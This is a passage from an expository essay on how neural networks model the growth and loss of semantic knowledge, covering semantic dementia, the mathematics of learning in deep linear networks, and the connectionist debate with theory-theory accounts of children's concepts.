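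Patients showed this pattern when they sorted pictures. The most severely affected were at or below chance in deciding whether fruits and vegetables were living or man-made, but made almost no mistakes choosing between land animals, air creatures, and fruits and vegetables. Warrington's idea that people enter Quillian's tree from the top would predict the opposite. However, the pattern was less clear when patients sorted written words, and few severely affected patients took that test. An apple in a bowl is also an odd example of a living thing, so some of the difficulty may lie in the question. The model's prediction about drawing failed: it left out a larger share of features for man-made objects than for animals, but the patients did not.

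Rogers, McClelland and their colleagues also describe some evidence from healthy people, in experiments that used magnetic pulses to disrupt the anterior temporal lobe, the region that shrinks in semantic dementia. The pulses slowed people more in identifying something as a golden retriever than as a dog. This helps answer the objection that the disease may also be doing unseen damage elsewhere in the brain. However, functional MRI scans of healthy people often fail to show activity in this region, partly because the signal there is poor.

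Treating the growth and loss of knowledge together gives one explanation for two bodies of evidence that psychologists had mostly studied separately. It also accounts for errors that occur in both, such as calling other animals "dog". The order of learning depends on which weight changes add up and which cancel. The order of loss, however, depends only on where the representations lie once learning is over, so a network that separated robins from canaries first but finished with the same arrangement would break down in the same way. The patients' decline is therefore evidence about how adults represent concepts, but it doesn't show how children acquire them.

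## The mathematical case: learning in deep linear networks

Rogers and McClelland saw that their network separates its items in nearly the same order as the eigenvectors of its training table, but they couldn't derive one order from the other because the network's units use the logistic function. This function makes each unit's output nonlinear in its input. As a result, there is no known formula for the network's weights partway through training, so the only way to find out what the network will do is to run it.

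Andrew Saxe, McClelland and the physicist Surya Ganguli removed the logistic function, leaving a deep linear network, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum unchanged. In *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks* (2013), they presented a formula for how such a network learns and used it to prove that the network must learn broad distinctions first on a certain kind of hierarchical data. They published the derivation in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) and a fuller theory in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019).

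Adding a hidden layer to a linear network doesn't let it compute anything new. Its units only add their weighted inputs, so one layer of weights can compute anything that two can. Saxe, in his *Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, treats this limitation as an advantage. If a linear network learns differently with a hidden layer than without one, the difference must come from depth alone.

### The network and its training table

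The network has one input unit for each item, a layer of hidden units, and one output unit for each property. For input activities x, the hidden activities are h = W₁x and the outputs are W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers. Unlike Rumelhart's network, it has no relation units, so when the "canary" unit is on, the network must output all the canary's properties at once.

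A table of four items and seven properties is small enough to work through by hand. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli simulate the same table, apart from a scaling factor, in the *Supplementary Information* to their 2019 article.

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
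| can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory uses two summaries of the training examples. The input-output correlation matrix records how strongly each input goes with each output. Each entry is the product of one input and one output, summed over all the examples. Since each item here has its own input unit, this matrix is the table itself. The input correlation matrix does the same for pairs of inputs. Here it has a 1 for each input paired with itself and a 0 for every other pair, which is what it means for the inputs to be uncorrelated.

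When the learning rate is small, a linear network's learning depends on the training examples only through these two matrices. A pattern involving three or more properties affects learning only to the extent that it shows up in pairs of properties.

### Splitting the table into modes

Singular value decomposition splits a table into modes. Each mode consists of a list v with one number per item, a list u with one number per property, and a singular value s, which gives the mode's strength. A mode contributes s × u × v to each cell of the table, using the numbers in u and v for that cell's property and item. The modes' contributions add up to the original table.

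The modes of the four-item table follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom and one with each member of the other kingdom. If the animals are weighted +1 and the plants −1, the canary's weighted counts add up to 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The same sum gives 3 for the salmon and −3 for each plant, so the whole pattern is multiplied by 3. This makes the pattern a mode, and its singular value is √3, the square root of the multiplier. Weighting all four items +1 gives a multiplier of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 and a singular value of √7. Weighting the canary +1, the salmon −1 and the plants 0 gives a multiplier of 3 − 2 = 1 and a singular value of 1.

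| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| common to all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7, or 2.65 |
| animal–plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3, or 1.73 |
| bird–fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tree–flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The common mode has no counterpart among the eigenvectors that Rogers and McClelland calculated, because covariances subtract each property's average. In this table the common mode holds exactly those averages, which are 1 for "can grow", 0.5 for "can move" and 0.25 for "can fly". It is the strongest mode, but it does not separate the items.

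### How a mode grows

Each mode has a strength in each layer of weights. Call the strength from the items to the hidden units c and the strength from the hidden units to the properties d. The network as a whole then expresses the mode with strength a = c × d, which starts near zero and should end at s. Backpropagation multiplies the remaining error by the strength of the other layer, so the two strengths change as follows:

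τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Time t is in epochs, and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If c and d start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The growth of a mode therefore depends on how much of it is still missing (s − a) and also on how much the network has already learned (a). This is the self-reinforcing process that Rogers and McClelland described. Saxe and colleagues solved the equation for a starting strength a₀:

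a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve. While a is small, it doubles every 0.35τ/s. In the example, the common mode doubles every 0.13τ, the animal–plant mode every 0.20τ and the bird–fish mode every 0.35τ. Each mode has to double about ten times before it becomes sizable, so a moderate difference in strength causes a long delay.

A mode reaches half its final strength at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). It takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value. The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. The table gives both times for a starting strength of 0.001, along with the times for a shallow network, which has no hidden layer.

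| Mode | Deep: half strength | Deep: within 0.001 | Shallow: half strength | Shallow: within 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common to all | 1.49τ | 2.98τ | 0.69τ | 7.88τ |
| animal–plant | 2.15τ | 4.31τ | 0.69τ | 7.46τ |
| bird–fish, tree–flower | 3.45τ | 6.91τ | 0.69τ | 6.91τ |

With a learning rate of 0.01, τ is 100 epochs, so the deep network would reach half strength on the animal–plant mode at epoch 215 and on the bird–fish mode at epoch 345. The bird–fish and tree–flower modes have equal singular values and grow together.

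The smaller the starting strength, the more the curves look like a series of sudden stages. A mode's main rise takes about 2τ/s whatever its starting strength, but a smaller start makes the delay before it longer. If the starting strength is a millionth instead of a thousandth, the bird–fish mode reaches half strength at 6.91τ instead of 3.45τ. Saxe and colleagues connect this pattern with reports that children go through long periods of little change and then improve quickly.

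### Why the shallow network learns everything at once

In the shallow network a mode has only one strength, b, and nothing multiplies the error on its way to the weights:

τ db/dt = s − b

In a shallow network, a strong mode grows faster than a weak one but has proportionally further to go. If the modes start from zero, they all follow the same curve, b = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so at any moment each has completed the same fraction of its growth. The network therefore learns to tell plants from animals at the same proportional rate as it learns to tell birds from fish. It also reaches half strength on every mode before the deep network has made much progress on any.

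One equation covers networks of any depth. With n layers of weights, all starting at equal strength, a mode grows according to

τ da/dt = n a^(2 − 2/n) (s − a)

With one layer the exponent is 0, so the strength already reached has no effect on growth. Adding the first hidden layer changes this, because the exponent is 1 with two layers and 4/3 with three. Saxe and colleagues found that, once the learning rate is adjusted for depth, further layers slow learning slightly but don't change the S-shape. They also found that every hidden layer contains all the distinctions, broad and fine, and that the layers differ only in how strongly they express them. So this kind of network learns broad distinctions before fine ones, but doesn't arrange them from broad to fine across its layers.

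### The hidden representation

Progressive differentiation concerns the patterns in the hidden layer, and the theory gives these too. Half the growth of each mode takes place in each layer of weights, so the position of an item along a mode, in the hidden layer, is

h = √a(t) × v

The activity of any single hidden unit also depends on the random starting weights, which in effect rotate the whole arrangement. Clustering and multidimensional scaling use only the distances between items, which rotation doesn't change.

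At the start of training in the example, every pair of items is 0.045 apart. By 2τ the canary is 0.83 from the oak but only 0.32 from the salmon. By the end of training, the distances are 1.65 and 1.41, so the canary is almost as far from the salmon as from the oak. The distance between plants and animals is therefore largest, relative to the distance between the two animals, in the middle of training. Saxe and colleagues mapped the paths that the formula predicts for a larger hierarchy, and their map closely resembled the one Rogers and McClelland had made by running a nonlinear network.

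The same formula predicts how far the network will extend a new fact. If the network is taught that the canary has a new property, and only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output change, other items also get a share of the property. Each item's share depends on how similar its hidden pattern is to the canary's (the dot product of the two patterns, divided by the squared length of the canary's). When the fact is taught at 1.5τ, the salmon gets 0.95 of the property and the oak 0.77. At the end of training, they get 0.37 and 0.14. Saxe and colleagues compare this with studies in which young children extend a new fact about one living thing to distant relatives, while older children extend it only to close ones.

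### Why broader splits have larger singular values

The four-item table was written to have a stronger animal–plant mode. To show that hierarchical data have this form in general, Saxe and colleagues had to define hierarchical data, and they based their definition on the idea of an evolutionary tree.

The items are the tips of a tree with several levels of branches. Each property starts at the root with a value of +1 or −1, chosen with equal probability. The value passes down the tree, with a small probability f of flipping its sign on each branch, until every item has a value. The next property starts again at the root. "Can move" might begin as +1, flip on the branch leading to the plants and stay the same everywhere else. The categories are not built into any property, but items that separated recently will agree on more properties.

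Take eight items arranged like Rumelhart's, with two kingdoms, two groups in each and two items in each group, and let f be 0.1. If 1 means that two items agree on everything and 0 that they agree no more than chance, the similarity of two birds is 0.64, that of a bird and a fish is 0.41, and that of a bird and a tree is 0.26. The multipliers come from adding and subtracting, as before:

| Split | Calculation | Multiplier | Relative singular value |
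|---|---|---|---|
| plants from animals | 1 + 0.64 + 2(0.41) − 4(0.26) | 1.41 | 1.98 |
| birds from fish, trees from flowers | 1 + 0.64 − 2(0.41) | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| one bird from the other | 1 − 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |

The broad split is stronger because each of its properties separates more items, not because more properties change there. In this model, the chance of a flip is the same on every branch, so about as many properties change on the branch to "animal" as on the branch to "canary". But four items inherit a change on the "animal" branch, while only one inherits a change on the "canary" branch.

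Saxe and colleagues proved that the singular value falls with every step down the tree, for any number of levels and any regular pattern of branching, provided there are very many properties. In a simulation with six levels and only 200 properties, the singular values were already close to the predicted ones. If each branch divides into many, the time needed to learn a level grows roughly with the square root of the number of branches at that level, so each finer level takes longer than the one before. But the result is specific to this model of the data, and Saxe and colleagues also construct similarity patterns in which a middle level has the largest singular value.

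In Rumelhart's table, the split between plants and animals accounts for 43% of the variance, and the split between birds and fish accounts for 20%. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of these shares, so the second split should take about one and a half times as long to learn as the first. Rogers and McClelland found the first split in place at epoch 100 and the second at epoch 150, which fits this rough estimate. But they checked only every 50 epochs, and their network wasn't linear, so the agreement may be partly luck.

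### What has been proved, and for which networks

The proof has two parts. The first is the growth formula, which holds exactly under these conditions:

- The units are linear, and the network learns by reducing its squared error.
- The learning rate is so small that the weights change smoothly.
- The inputs are uncorrelated.
- The starting weights already line up with the modes of the data, so that each mode grows without affecting the others.
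- Each mode starts with the same strength in both layers, and that strength is small.

The second part is the theorem about branching data. Put the two together and progressive differentiation has to follow.

A network that starts from random weights doesn't exactly meet the condition about lining up, because those weights are set without reference to the modes of its data. In the full equations, modes that overlap in the hidden layer compete, which pushes them apart. Saxe and colleagues argued that small random weights come close enough to the ideal start, and they supported this with simulations. In one, which used 32 items with 1,000 properties from a five-level tree, the learning curves from small random weights stayed near the predicted ones. So did the curves of a network whose units had S-shaped response functions, though the researchers warned that this match probably depends on the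 problem.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Implicit Regularization of Discrete Gradient Dynamics in Linear Neural Networks*, proved that as the starting strength shrinks towards zero, and with time rescaled to match, each mode's curve becomes a sudden jump, with the mode absent until a time proportional to 1/s and complete after it. They proved a similar result for training in discrete steps, as long as the steps are small compared with the gaps between singular values. They also allowed correlated inputs, if the main directions of variation in the inputs nearly coincide with the modes. On a scale from 0 to 1, three standard image collections missed the original condition of uncorrelated inputs by about 0.7, but missed the weaker condition by only 0.03, 0.03 and 0.17. The theorems still require the starting weights to line up with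 the modes.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures that the same kind of step-by-step learning occurs in the limit as random starting weights approach zero. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a paper on methods of updating weights, calls learning in order of singular value a standard result and derives it again, assuming uncorrelated inputs and balanced, vanishingly small starting weights.

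The small start matters as much as anything else on the list. Wendin and Altafini (2025) point out in their survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, that balanced and aligned weights aren't enough by themselves to make a network learn its modes one after another. In the four-item example, the broad-to-fine order disappears if every mode starts at 0.5 instead of 0.001. The bird–fish mode is then at half strength before training begins, and the common and animal–plant modes reach half strength at 0.28τ and 0.26τ.

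Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, even though a robin looks much like a canary. They did so partly because Rogers and McClelland had given each item its own input unit, and they note that progressive differentiation still occurred in simulations that relaxed the assumption. In the *Supplementary Information* they suggest that the input could represent the output of a system that has already recognised the item, or activity in a part of the hippocampus that makes similar patterns more distinct. Any set of input patterns of equal length and at right angles to one another gives the same learning, so each item doesn't need its own unit.

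Linearity sets a firmer limit, because a linear network can't combine the item with the relation, as Rumelhart's hidden layer does, to give different answers to "canary can" and "canary has". Saxe and colleagues list such context-dependent computation and the effects of dementia among the things their theory doesn't cover. So the theory explains mathematically how the network's knowledge grows, but the account of how that knowledge breaks down still rests on simulations.

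### Why the network briefly credits salmon with flight

In the four-item table, the entry for "salmon can fly" is 0, and the network's output for it also starts very close to 0. Unlike a simple learner's output, the deep network's output then moves away from 0 during training, because it sums contributions from three modes that the network learns at different times.

Once all three modes are fully learned, the common mode contributes 0.25 to the fish's output for "can fly", because one item in four can fly. The animal–plant mode adds another 0.25, because flying is more common among animals than plants. The bird–fish mode contributes −0.5, which brings the total to 0. For the canary, the first two contributions are the same, but the bird–fish mode contributes +0.5, so the total is 1.

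| Time | Common mode learned | Animal–plant mode learned | Bird–fish mode learned | "Salmon can fly" | "Canary can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0τ | 7% | 2% | 1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1.5τ | 51% | 9% | 2% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 2.0τ | 94% | 37% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 2.6τ | 100% | 82% | 15% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 3.5τ | 100% | 99% | 52% | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 5.0τ | 100% | 100% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The output for "salmon can fly" peaks at about 0.38 and then returns to 0, although no training example had a salmon flying. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation. It also happens with plants, where the output for "oak can move" rises to about 0.31 before the network learns the animal–plant mode.

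Backpropagation can make a correct answer worse because it reduces the total error, and at this stage the canary and the salmon still share almost the same hidden pattern. If the network answers 0 for both, the squared errors are 1 for the canary and 0 for the salmon. If it answers 0.5 for both, each squared error is 0.25, so the total is halved even though the salmon's answer is worse. The output for "has leaves" rose in the same way for the pine in Rogers and McClelland's simulation. The formula predicts that this will happen to answers to which different modes contribute with different signs. The closer together the singular values of two modes are, the sooner the second mode corrects the first.

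A shallow network never goes through this. Its modes all grow in proportion to one another, so every output moves in one direction from its starting value to its final one. In the example, this happens because a single weight connects "salmon" to "can fly", only lessons about the salmon change it, and those lessons always have a target of 0. The proof requires uncorrelated inputs, because if the canary and the salmon shared some input units, lessons about one would affect the other even without a hidden layer.

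Children make similar errors. Saxe and colleagues take their example from Carey, who found that some children believe worms have bones. Nobody is likely to have taught them this, and they can't have seen it. If learning consisted of collecting associations between particular things and particular properties, children's knowledge of worms should only improve, so the error would be hard to explain. A deep network would be expected to make this error after it has separated animals from plants but before it has separated worms from the animals with skeletons. The error could also be much larger than in the four-item table, where the salmon's output for flying stays below 0.5 because only half the animals can fly. If most of the animals a child knows about have bones, the shared answer for "animal" will be close to yes.

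The theory also predicts that the mistaken belief will be weak at first, grow as the child learns more about animals, and fade when the child begins to tell kinds of animal apart. A single interview at one age can't test that prediction. It also can't rule out that the child reasoned their way to the answer, for instance by thinking that an animal needs bones to hold itself up or to move.

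## The case that concepts depend on theories

If children believe that worms have bones because they have reasoned about what bones are for, the mistake fits theory-theory. Its supporters think that such reasoning shapes all of children's concepts, determining which things they group together, which properties they treat as important and what they infer from a new fact. Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, who set out the view in 1994, compare children's knowledge with scientific theories because both are used to predict and explain events. If they are right, a network that only learns which properties occur together lacks something essential, and it may learn in an order similar to children's for the wrong reason.

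Rogers and McClelland answer theory-theory at length in their book. They produced behaviour in Rumelhart's network similar to some of the evidence for theory-theory. They also describe how a larger network might account for the evidence about causes, but they did not build one.

### Which properties count

In 1985 Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin asked why some sets of things, such as dogs, make natural categories and others don't. Things that are blue until 2010 and green afterwards are a well-defined set but not a natural category. Murphy and Medin argued that the resemblance among dogs isn't enough to explain the difference, because resemblance depends on how much each property counts. For example, if stripes count for enough, a zebra is more like a barber pole than like a horse.

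No single weighting of properties works for every kind of thing. Rogers and McClelland describe a 1991 experiment in which Macario showed children wax objects of different shapes and colours. Children who were told that a toy alligator liked to eat one of the objects guessed that it would also eat others of the same colour. Children who were told that it liked to play with the object chose others of the same shape. So the children apparently had to know whether something was food or a toy before they could tell which properties mattered. This is circular if children sort things into foods and toys by similarity, because they would need to know which properties matter before they could judge similarity.

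Theory-theorists escape this circle by appealing to causes. A fruit's colour comes from the biological processes that make it that kind of fruit, whereas a ball rolls because it is round, whatever its colour. Keil adds that causes make certain properties occur together in the world. The properties that help birds fly, for instance, form a tight cluster, and few things fall between that cluster and others. He thinks beliefs about these causes make the clustered properties easier to learn and remember.

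Rogers and McClelland accept that the clusters exist but argue that a learner can find them without beliefs about causes. In Simulation 6.1 they trained the network on 16 invented items, with arbitrary labels that suggested no causes. Each item had six properties, and each property belonged to four items. Half the properties came in sets of three that always occurred together, and the rest were assigned at random. Although all the properties were equally common, the network grouped the items by the sets and learned the properties in those sets much sooner than the others. This matches Keil's general claim about what is easy to learn, though it doesn't model a particular experiment's results.

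Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues found evidence that seems to require more than this. They described two birds to adults, one that lived near the ocean and ate fish, and one that was grey and ate fish. Students' lists of bird properties suggested that the properties in each pair occur together equally often, but people see a causal link only in the first pair. Participants judged the bird that lived near the ocean to be more typical.

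Rogers and McClelland reply that living near the ocean may go with many other properties of birds, while being grey goes with few. To show that this could matter, they repeated Simulation 6.1 with added pairs of properties that always occurred together but varied independently of everything else. The network learned these pairs sooner than the scattered properties but far later than the larger sets. They also cite an experiment by Billman and Knutson, in which people studied drawings of imaginary animals and relied more on a correlated pair of features if those features were also correlated with others. Both people and networks therefore respond to larger patterns, but the reply to Ahn also requires living near the ocean to have more such links than being grey, which Rogers and McClelland suggest but do not measure.

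Simulation 6.3 addresses Macario's result. Rogers and McClelland gave each of the network's plants and animals a size and a brightness. Among the plants, all the trees were large and all the flowers small, while brightness varied freely. Among the animals, the birds were bright and the fish dull, while size varied freely. After training, they used the procedure from the sparrow test to find representations for four new objects that differed in size and brightness. The network grouped these objects by size when they had roots and by brightness when they had skin.

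The network did this because the patterns that produce "has roots" all lie in one region, where large things are trees, small things are flowers, and brightness makes little difference. The weight of a property can therefore depend on the category without anyone supplying the category in advance. The simulation has the same form as Macario's experiment but different content. Rogers and McClelland made up the pattern of sizes and brightnesses, so the simulation does not establish whether real foods and toys offer children an equally clear pattern.

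Prior knowledge also affects how quickly people learn new categories. Murphy and Allopenna found that adults learned more easily about an unfamiliar Arctic vehicle with runners, thick insulation and a tank of antifreeze than about an unfamiliar jungle vehicle with runners, aluminium foil and a tank of sand. Rogers and McClelland expect their network to show a similar effect, because it could find a pattern that comes close to fitting a new plant with roots, petals and bark, but not one for a thing with roots, wings and gills. They base this on how the network works and report no simulation of it.

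### How coherent a category has to be

Saxe and colleagues turned the coherence of a category into a number. They consider a table of N<sub>o</sub> objects and N<sub>f</sub> features that consists mostly of noise. Hidden in it is a category of K<sub>o</sub> objects that tend to share K<sub>f</sub> features. Each of these features occurs in a member of the category with probability p, while features elsewhere in the table occur with a lower probability q. The signal-to-noise ratio measures how far the category stands out:

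SNR = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

The coherence of the category is then

C = SNR · K<sub>o</sub>K<sub>f</sub> / √(N<sub>o</sub>N<sub>f</sub>)

If C is 1 or less, a deep linear network doesn't learn the category at all. When C is above 1, the network identifies the members and their shared features more accurately as C increases.

In their example, the table has 1,000 objects and 1,600 features, and the category has 40 of each. With an SNR of 1 (for example, when p = 0.4 and q = 0.1), C is 1,600/1,265, or 1.26. Saxe and colleagues say the network can easily learn this category. "Easily" seems generous for a value so close to the threshold, though the category fills only a thousandth of the table. If p were 0.7 instead, the SNR would be 4 and C about 5. If the table had twice as many objects and twice as many features and the category stayed the same size, C would fall from 1.26 to 0.63 and the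 network would fail to learn the category. Coherence therefore depends on everything else the network has to learn, as well as on the category.

Saxe and colleagues present this as a solution to the circularity problem. The earlier table of the canary, salmon, oak and rose shows how it works. Suppose a learner first guesses that the canary's three properties (growing, moving and flying) are the important ones. Scoring each item by how many of these properties it has gives the canary 3, the salmon 2, and the oak and the rose 1 each. The learner can then score each property by adding up the scores of the items that have it. "Can move" gets 5 and "has roots" gets 2, so moving already counts for more, although nobody has told the learner which items are animals. The learner can use these property scores to improve the item scores, then repeat the process. A deep network does something similar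 when the weights on either side of its hidden layer strengthen each other. It finds the members of a category and the important properties together, so neither has to come first.

This answers Murphy and Medin's charge that similarity is circular, but not their complaint that it can be made to fit almost anything, because the formula takes the list of features as given. Describing the same 40 objects with 80 shared features instead of 40 would nearly double C. Something has to determine what counts as one feature, and a theory-theorist can say that theories do. The formula also applies only to separate categories in random noise, and Saxe and colleagues list the discovery of causal structure among the abilities that their linear network lacks.

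### Why weight and body heat extend differently

People also generalize a new fact differently depending on what it is about. Susan Gelman and Ellen Markman tested this with preschoolers in 1986. As Rogers and McClelland describe the study, children saw a brontosaurus, which they were told was a "dinosaur", and a hippopotamus. They then saw a triceratops, which the experimenter also called a dinosaur, although it looked more like the hippopotamus. Children who had learned that the dinosaur had cold blood and the hippo had warm blood tended to say that the triceratops had cold blood. Of those who had instead learned that the dinosaur weighed ten tons and the hippo one, most either guessed that the triceratops weighed one ton or were unsure, and only a few consistently said ten.

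Children group a triceratops with a brontosaurus when asked about its blood, and with a hippopotamus when asked about its weight. A single tree of categories can't produce both answers, because it would have to group the triceratops differently for each question. Theory-theorists say that children draw on an informal biology for blood and an informal physics for weight.

Simulation 7.2 reproduces the result with invented animals. Rogers and McClelland taught the network a name, a weight and a blood temperature for each of two animals, one small and dull and the other large and bright. They then introduced a third animal that looked like the small one but had the large one's name. The table shows how strongly the network activated each of the new facts.

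| New fact | Small, dull animal | Large, bright animal | Third animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| has cold blood | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| has warm blood | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| is ten tons | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| is one ton | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.61 |

The network gave the third animal the blood temperature of the animal with the same name and the weight of the animal it looked like. The preference was weaker for weight, as it was in the children. The network behaved this way because things with the same basic-level name in its training facts usually had the same parts, so its hidden layer grouped items in much the same way for names as for "has" facts. It grouped them differently for "is" facts, which mostly concern appearance.

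This is the closest match between a simulation and an experiment in the whole exchange, but it depends on the researchers' choice to enter blood temperature as something an animal "has" and weight as something it "is". A child who hears about cold blood for the first time has to work out what kind of fact it is. Rogers and McClelland ask theory-theorists much the same question, how a child can tell that body heat belongs to biology and weight to physics, but the simulation doesn't explain this either.

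### Reorganising what a child knows about living things

Progressive differentiation only divides categories. Susan Carey argued in 1985 that children's knowledge of living things changes in a way that division can't explain. In one of her studies, which Rogers and McClelland summarise, children saw unfamiliar animals and answered questions such as whether an aardvark has a heart. Four-year-olds judged by resemblance to people, so they were most willing to say that an aardvark breathes, sleeps and has bones, less willing for a dodo, and least willing for a "stinkoo", a kind of worm. Older children said that all animals eat and breathe, but largely restricted bones to vertebrates.

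Carey concluded that children build a new theory of biology between the ages of four and ten. She thinks a four-year-old understands growth much as adults understand behaviour, so that something might grow because it "gets the idea" from other growing things. Four-year-olds know about plants and animals, and may even know that both grow, but in Carey's view they lack the concept of a living thing, because grouping plants with animals doesn't yet help them explain anything. By ten, children see eating, growth, reproduction and death as consequences of a nature that plants and animals share. Carey calls this merging of two concepts, plant and animal, into a new one coalescence.

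Her results show that as children get older, they extend a new fact more narrowly, begin to treat different kinds of fact differently, and merge some of their concepts. Simulation 7.1 covers only the first two changes. Rogers and McClelland stopped training at two points and taught the network that the maple "can queem", "has a queem" or "is queem". They changed only the weights leading to the new output, and then checked which other items activated it.

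| Fact about the maple | Extended to, after 500 epochs | Extended to, after 2,500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| can queem | all the plants | all the plants |
| has a queem | all the plants | the other trees |
| is queem | all the plants, and slightly to animals | mostly plants, unevenly, and some other things |

Saxe and his colleagues later derived only the narrowing for their linear network. In Simulation 7.1, the network also begins to treat "can", "has" and "is" facts differently.

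In Simulation 7.3, Rogers and McClelland tried to produce a merger. They first trained the network only on "is" facts, which mostly describe appearance. After 500 epochs it had grouped the items largely by colour, with the rose, the robin, the salmon and the maple together because all four were red in the training facts. When they added the other kinds of fact, the network regrouped the items into trees, flowers, birds and fish. It couldn't have reached these groups by dividing the colour groups, because the flowers had been scattered among several of them. The same thing happened when the researchers gradually made the other facts more common.

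A third version kept the training facts the same throughout, but required the network to produce an item's "is" properties whatever the question. The network again grouped items largely by colour at first, then replaced these groups with biological ones. This version matters most for Carey's argument because it shows that a network can reorganise its representations without a change in what it is taught. Appearance dominated early because the network had to produce it for every question, and the other facts prevailed later because they supported the same groupings.

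The simulation demonstrates a mechanism for reorganisation, which Rogers and McClelland note is missing from Carey's account. It doesn't reproduce her data, and they didn't intend it to. Nor do they claim that children first sort things by colour. The groups that emerged were kinds of plant and animal, not a single category of living things. The result also limits what the earlier simulations can show about progressive differentiation. The same kind of network didn't begin by separating plants from animals, or by making any other biological division, only because facts about appearance came earlier or more often in its training.

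### Causes and appearances

None of these simulations includes cause and effect. The most direct evidence for the theory-theory comes from experiments that do. Rogers and McClelland describe one by Gopnik and David Sobel (2000), who showed three- and four-year-olds a box and some blocks of different shapes and colours. Certain blocks made the box light up and play music when the experimenter put them on it. When the experimenter called one of these a "blicket", the children tended to give the same name to another block that set off the box, even if it was a different colour.

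In a control condition, the experimenter held a block above the box and touched the box with a finger at the same moment. The lights and music came on as before, but now the children extended the name by colour or shape. Although the block appeared with the lights and music in both conditions, it did not seem to cause them in the control condition.

Knowledge of causes can also outweigh an animal's present appearance when people decide what it is. Keil told children about a raccoon that had come to look like a skunk. Young children accepted that it was now a skunk, however the change had happened. Older children rejected this if the raccoon was wearing a costume, but many accepted it if the animal had grown up looking like a skunk after scientists gave it an injection as a baby.

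Rogers and McClelland call their treatment of these results an informal sketch. They imagine a network that receives a series of events, predicts what will happen next and keeps a trace of what has already happened. Such a network might learn that people in costumes go back to looking like themselves, and that touching a machine is more likely to set it off than waving something above it. It might also learn to represent tools by what they do, since telephones of many shapes and colours do the same job. It might then treat the blickets in the same way.

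They support the sketch with two existing simulations. Munakata and colleagues trained a network on moving objects, and it learned to keep representing an object while a screen hid it, which is a little like keeping track of the raccoon inside the costume. Rogers and Griffin trained a network on objects that jumped over obstacles. When a new object jumped over an obstacle, the network stopped predicting a jump once the obstacle was gone. When the obstacle had been out of the object's way, the network still predicted a jump at the same place. These networks can evidently learn what an event depends on, but neither simulation includes blickets, costumes or names.

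A later study by Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik gives more exact results for a model to match. Two blocks together set off the box, and then the experimenter tried block A alone. Children called block B a blicket 94% of the time if A failed but only 34% of the time if A worked, although they saw nothing new happen to B in either case. Rogers and McClelland suggest that a network could adjust its representations of both blocks until they fit both events. The network would then attribute the music to B if A failed, but mostly to A if A worked. This predicts the direction of the difference, but predicting its size would require a simulation.

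Theory-theorists also point out that children explain their judgments and look for explanations. Some of the children Gopnik tested tried to open the blickets, apparently to see what was inside. Rogers and McClelland treat an explanation as one more output that a network could learn to produce from hearing other people explain things. They note that explanations are often a poor guide to how someone reached a judgment. When Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, the shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by four to one, but said they had chosen for the weave or the colour. This weakens the case for inferring a theory from what a child says, but it doesn't affect the blicket results, which depend on what the children did.

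### The objections of Marcus and Keil

Keil and the psychologist Gary Marcus returned to the dispute in *Concepts, correlations, and some challenges for connectionist cognition* (Marcus and Keil, 2008), a commentary on a summary of the book. They argue that few of the simulations deliver what Rogers and McClelland promise. They call the models "seriously underconstrained, importantly incomplete, and psychologically implausible", and complain that Rogers and McClelland dwell on successes and give too little attention to limitations that other researchers had already pointed out.

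Rogers and McClelland concede in their book that their simulations don't capture the full richness of human concepts. They suspect the cause is the small set of facts they trained the models on, rather than the mechanism. They also argue that theory-theory is incomplete, because its proponents seldom specify how a mind stores, applies or changes a theory.

That is a reasonable defence against the charge that the models are incomplete, but a weaker one against the charge that they are underconstrained. The network in Simulation 6.3 learned that size matters for plants because the researchers gave it training facts in which size did matter, and the early colour groups in Simulation 7.3 depended on how often the researchers presented each kind of fact. If a model can fit either of two opposite results, given suitable training facts, it explains the actual result only if someone shows that children's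 experience resembles those facts. The theories that Carey and Keil attribute to children face a similar problem if researchers infer each theory from the judgments it is supposed to explain.

### Separating covariation from cause

The two sides often predict the same behaviour because causes produce covariation, so a learner that tracks either will treat wings and feathers as important. Better evidence would come from cases in which a learner that tracks causes would behave differently from one that tracks covariation.

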